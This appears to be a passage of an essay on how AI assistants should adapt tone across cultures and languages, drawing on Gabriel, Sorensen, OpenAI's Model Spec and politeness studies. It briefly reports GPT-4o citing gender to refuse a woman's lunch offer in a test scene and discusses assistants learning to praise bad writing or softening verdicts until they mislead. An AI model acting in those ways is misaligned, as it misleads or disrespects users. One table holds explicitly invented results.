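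A Korean engineer might write in English, "Check my report. Say what is wrong." The bluntness may come from limited English rather than a preference for bluntness, so an assistant that mirrored it could be brusque by mistake. Inferring Korean norms from the engineer's grammar would be riskier still. Using the same courteous but explicit tone for all users would serve this engineer best, because hints are often hard to interpret in a foreign language. For example, "You might want to revisit section two" can be a polite way of saying that section two is wrong, but a learner may think the revision is optional.

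A woman who left Iran partly to escape its expectations of women may still write in Persian, her first language. An assistant that treats her language or birthplace as a request for Iranian manners brings back the expectations she left. In a test scene set in Iran, GPT-4o cited gender as a reason to refuse a woman's offer of lunch, which shows how this can go wrong. Another migrant from the same city may miss Iranian manners and want them back. The two could look identical to the assistant, even with better cultural data, so they would have to say what they want.

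The last case is a company owner who expects subordinates to defer to him and sees the assistant as one of them. By his norms, subordinates show respect by using humble forms of address and by not telling a superior that he is wrong. The assistant can use the humble forms, but if it also withholds criticism, he won't get the advice he asked for.

One of his junior employees may accept condescending answers because her superiors have always spoken to her that way. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that preferences adapt, so people with few opportunities may come to want less. If the employee's choices went into the preference data, they would be recorded as a preference for condescension, and training would make the assistant more condescending. Gabriel also points out that people have preferences about how others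 behave, and that counting these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. If the owner wants help reprimanding an employee who used a familiar verb ending, his norms concern the employee's behavior as well as the assistant's.

### Three kinds of pluralism, applied to tone

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways one model can serve people who disagree. Their definitions are about the content of answers, and the third column of the table extends them to tone.

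| Kind | Definition | Applied to tone |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The model gives every reasonable answer, or one answer that combines them | Users get the same advice in several tones |
| Steerable | The model follows a given attribute, such as a culture or a value | Someone tells the model which tone to use, or it infers one |
| Distributional | The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | If 62% of people want warmth, 62% of replies are warm |

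The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. It suits contested questions, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover several perspectives. Giving every reply in several tones would soon become tedious, but an assistant could do it once, by showing a new user the same reply in two or three tones and asking which to keep.

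When 62% of people prefer a warm tone and the rest prefer plain answers, RLHF makes nearly all of an assistant's replies warm. Under distributional pluralism, the assistant would match the population's proportions instead. But if it picked a tone at random in those proportions, people would get the one they want in 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38 of replies, or about 53%, compared with 62% if it were always warm. Matching the proportions helps researchers who want to simulate a population, but it doesn't help a user who wants plain answers.

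The remaining option is steerable pluralism, under which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places both cultural alignment and personalisation. The difference matters a great deal to the migrant, because in cultural alignment a developer selects an attribute on her behalf, while personalisation can start from what she asks for.

### Fair ways of choosing

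Gabriel argues that developers need a fair way to choose principles for AI, rather than trying to find the one true morality and build it into machines. People reasonably disagree about values, so building in one morality would impose some people's values on others. Gabriel considers three ways to choose. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different outlooks endorse for their own reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine individual views, for example by voting.

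Consensus gives little guidance on tone. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant should be respectful, but Gabriel asks whether such words are placeholders that conceal disagreement. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found substantial differences in how they interpreted the same terms. Voting would let a narrow majority choose the assistant's tone for everyone else.

The veil of ignorance is more helpful. Someone who didn't know whether she would speak Swahili or English, or be the owner or the junior employee, would have good reason to reject any arrangement that gave speakers of some languages less candid advice. She would also want to be able to change the assistant's tone if it didn't suit her. Gabriel doesn't apply the idea to tone, and people behind the veil could still disagree about the default tone.

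Tone also differs from most of the matters Gabriel discusses because it doesn't have to be the same for everyone. A court system needs one standard of fairness for an algorithm that recommends parole, but an assistant can give one user brisk replies and another gentle ones.

### Letting users choose

Sorensen and colleagues defend this kind of customisation within limits. They want people to be able to steer models towards many attributes, but not towards others, such as hate speech.

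Letting users set the tone themselves can suit more people than a separate default for each country, even if few people change the setting. Suppose 57% of people in one country and 43% in another prefer the warmer reply, and the countries are equally large. One tone for both suits half of all users, and a separate default for each country suits 57%. A single default with a user setting also suits 57% if 14% of the people who dislike the default change it. Combining country defaults with a setting used at the same rate would suit about 63%.

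Many people never look for tone controls, and a label such as "direct" has no fixed meaning across languages, since a direct reply in Japanese could still be softer than a cautious one in Hebrew. The default therefore still matters. In 2025 OpenAI described its own as warm, empathetic and helpful, which is itself a choice of tone.

An assistant could instead learn a user's taste from past conversations, which would help people who never change a setting. Gabriel's criticism of relying on observed choices, that people often choose things that harm them, applies here. Someone who always prefers the reply that praises their writing would teach the assistant to praise bad writing. Oh and colleagues add that the ability to steer a model towards a community's preferences could also help someone produce persuasion or misinformation tailored to a region. These objections apply much more strongly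 to learning which verdicts a user likes than to learning whether the user likes short replies.

### When a local norm is harmful

Cultural fit could also become an excuse for prejudice. If most annotators somewhere preferred replies that mocked a minority, a reward model trained on their choices would score mockery highly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say their method reduces the influence of extreme preferences by giving a choice less weight the more strongly a general reward model's scores contradict it.

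This is only a partial answer, because disagreement with a general model is not the same as harm. Oh and colleagues say that they measure the size of the disagreement and do not analyse content. An insult that the general model fails to detect therefore keeps its full weight. In one set of tests, a reward model trained on all of a country's pairs agreed with participants in 27% of the cases where the general model did not. Weighting the pairs reduced this to 18%, so it suppressed distinctive preferences in general.

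As an alternative, Gabriel suggests that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices, even those a society widely supports. Such constraints could exclude mockery while still allowing a preference for formality. But someone has to decide where to draw the line, which again risks imposing one group's values. A rule against marking social rank, for example, would forbid ordinary Korean, whereas a rule against contempt is easy to defend in any language.

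### Changing the phrasing and keeping the verdict

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how the company adapts ChatGPT to particular countries, including a pilot for students in Estonia. OpenAI has adopted what looks like a natural compromise, allowing localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.

The rule builds on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave and ranks its instructions. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone, such as a user's history, can override them. The rules against lying and sycophancy rank higher, and only explicit instructions can override them. ChatGPT could therefore be more formal with a user who writes in Japanese, but the language would not justify hiding a fault. OpenAI commits to this limit in its own consumer products. It encourages but doesn't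 require other companies that build on its models to do the same, so users of their apps have a weaker guarantee.

Tone is probably not so easy to separate from verdict. OpenAI rules out white lies told to make someone feel better, but permits pleasantries that are unlikely to mislead. Whether a pleasantry misleads depends on the listener's conventions. A Persian speaker who plays down a compliment on their work deceives no one who knows the custom, but an English speaker who reads a literal translation might conclude that the work was poor. The rule could therefore allow a phrase in one language and forbid its translation in another.

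Hedges cause a similar problem. OpenAI lists "I think" and "it might be" as natural ways to signal that an answer could well be wrong, but people can also use such phrases just to be polite.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the compromise leaves open. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The approved reply gives three sentences of praise and a tentative suggestion, then mentions that the poem breaks the pattern but says this is fine for a modern haiku. The rejected reply only praises the poem. The approved reply contains more information, but a reader used to teachers who begin with the faults might take both replies as approval of the poem.

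Softening a criticism can easily change the judgment it conveys. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eating a burger and fries, and had a chatbot correct them. The direct chatbot told them not to eat the meal and to have fruit, vegetables and grains instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered those foods, so it never said that the burger was a bad choice. A third version revealed its disapproval through hesitations and apparent slips of the tongue.

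Politeness caused less anger than directness and was generally the most persuasive style, though participants found it boring. This is a reason to soften advice, but people can follow a suggestion without realising how strong the chatbot's recommendation was. Cox and colleagues also cite research on refusing a friend's request, in which words such as "could" and "may" made the refusal seem polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again.

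In another study they cite, a direct request followed by a reminder that the person was free to decide seemed less threatening than either a direct request alone or a polite one, and more people complied. This suggests a better method for an assistant, which could state its verdict openly and then add the courtesy: "The café would lose money on this street. It's your decision, and I can help you compare other sites."

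### What a test of comprehension would measure

To learn whether two phrasings convey the same verdict, researchers would have to ask readers what they understood, not only whether they liked the reply or followed the advice. People in several communities could read an assistant's assessment of a business plan in their own language, then say whether the assistant expected the plan to make money, how sure it seemed, and whether they would sign a lease for the business. The researchers would compare the first two answers with the verdict and confidence they had told the assistant to convey. The third would show whether readers would act on what they had understood.

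Half the plans should be sound. Otherwise, a reader who interpreted every polite reply as veiled criticism would get a perfect score. These invented results illustrate what such a test could show about the failing plans.

| Reply to a failing plan | Correctly understood by readers used to hints | Correctly understood by readers used to open criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 97% | 98% |
| Hint only | 93% | 65% |
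| Courteous, with the verdict stated | 96% | 96% |

In this example, giving everyone the hint would give both groups the same wording but leave one much worse informed. The courteous reply with a stated verdict would inform both, so developers could keep the verdict and adjust the courtesy to local taste.

The results could instead show that a stated verdict offends many readers in the first group so much that they stop using the assistant. No single phrasing would then be both acceptable and clear to everyone. The developer could phrase the verdict differently for each group, but would have to guess which group each reader belongs to, and a wrong guess could lead someone to lose a lease. Candour matters more when a lease is at stake, though for a haiku it may be reasonable to give up a little clarity to be kind.

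A useful test would cover the hard cases and include readers from several Spanish-speaking countries and people reading English as a second language. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90% comprehension, it would need about 430 readers per group if each reads one reply.
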